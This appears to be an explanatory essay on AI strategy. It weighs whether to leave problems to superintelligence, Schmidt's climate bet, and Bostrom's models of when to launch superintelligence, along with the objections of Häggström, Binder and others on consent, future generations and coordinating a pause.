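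Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. He accepts that his argument fails for goals simple enough to write down exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of one precise alloy, shape and size, and he agrees with Bostrom that people should be very careful. Even at 30%, building a superintelligence in the hope that it would turn out wise would be a poor bet.

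### Leaving the problem to AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers whether people should work only on alignment for now and leave other problems until later. The argument is that these problems will hardly matter if a superintelligence is not aligned, and that an aligned one can solve them.

The weakness of this advice is that some problems can't wait for superintelligence. Someone has to decide beforehand who builds the system, how much risk to accept and whose instructions it will follow. A race to build it can settle all three before the system exists, and the team that took the fewest precautions may win. The same paper notes that success with one challenge makes success with others more likely. For example, if people use AI early on to improve how society reasons, leaders are less likely to mishandle later decisions through ignorance. This is a reason to use today's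 imperfect AI to help with the decisions that come before superintelligence.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed a bet of this kind in a 2024 interview. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we are not organized to do it", and that AI's demand for energy would add to the problem. He continued, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

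In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus objects that AI's environmental harms are much better established than its benefits, which he describes as mostly promises. He also points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI, and argues that society should have a vote on a bet this big. He accuses Schmidt of treating different technologies as if they were the same. Marcus thinks the chatbots and video generators that use most of the power are unlikely to do much for the climate, while far less money goes to the specialised systems that might help.

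Marcus's doubts about what AI can do are out of date. He complained that language models could not reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles, but OpenAI's models have since proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been unsolved since 1991. This does not affect his point about who should decide.

Schmidt's own explanation also weakens the case for his bet. If the world misses its targets because it is badly organised, greater intelligence doesn't directly address the problem he identified. AI could still help by making clean energy so cheap that everyone adopts it out of self-interest, without needing to be organised. That is the best argument for the bet, but it doesn't require a choice between AI and limits on AI. A government could pay for research into better batteries and still make data centres run on clean power.

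### How long is safety worth waiting for?

Bostrom has given two very different answers about timing because he counted different people each time. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who could ever live. It estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

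Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor speed. If the settled galaxies remained habitable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the future. Reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would make up for that. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so he advises utilitarians who count all possible people to concentrate on reducing existential risk.

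The same paper considers the "person-affecting" view that what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. This view gives a reason to hurry, because people now alive could live to see the benefits only if progress is rapid. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out what the view implies. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a medical breakthrough.

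His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would reduce everybody's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years on average, while a failed one would kill everyone. Launching immediately instead of never raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk of failure, so the risk must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below about 33%.

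Slow medical research hardly affects the higher figure. If the new treatments arrived ten years after the launch, the limit would still be about 96%, because most people would live to receive them and the gain is so large.

If safety research keeps lowering the risk, the question is when to launch. Suppose the risk is now 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower it to 18%, which would save about two people in every hundred. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about two in every hundred would die because of the wait. In the model, the best wait is only eight months. The table gives some of the other results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

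| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. Bostrom's formula also implies that the level of risk at which people should stop waiting and launch does not depend on the initial risk. This threshold is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success, and r is the rate of safety progress. The threshold is about 3% if the risk falls by half each year, 19% if it falls by a tenth, and 69% if it falls by a hundredth.

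Bostrom then adds that people may care less about the distant future, that life after success may be better, and that each extra year may be worth less than the last. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, these changes together shorten the best wait from 9.4 years to 8.4. At a starting risk of 20%, they lengthen the wait from eight months to just over a year.

A further version assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends just as progress slows. By then the risk has roughly halved, to about 10% or 26% respectively. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

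### What the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström responds in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. He objects that Bostrom's model leaves out how much people care about future generations.

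Bostrom notes that one could interpret the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the simplest model also favours a launch that would certainly kill nine people in ten, provided that the survivors each get 1,400 years of life. Most people would find this monstrous, so they must care about more than life expectancy.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argues that some failures would be worse than death, for example if a powerful few aligned the AI with themselves and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Another asks why the main analysis gives no probability that ordinary medical research will slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He also writes that he would not endorse the person-affecting view on its own but sees it as one component of a more complicated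 view.

Changing what counts as a loss while people wait shows how much this component matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the continuing risk of some other catastrophe. In a model of this kind, only extinction counts as a loss during the wait, not individual deaths. Suppose that other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is then after 29 years instead of eight months. By that point, the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%.

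The choice between 29 years and eight months therefore depends heavily on whether the lives of people who do not yet exist should count. People might hope to put this philosophical question to a superintelligence, but they have to act on some answer before they build one. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* takes one side, and argues that we should assess AI the same way we assess housing, medicine or war.

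Even people who accept Bostrom's calculation would need coordination to follow it. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as work moving to secret or military projects or a temporary ban becoming permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months, so a 1.3-year pause would probably require the leader's rivals to stop as well.
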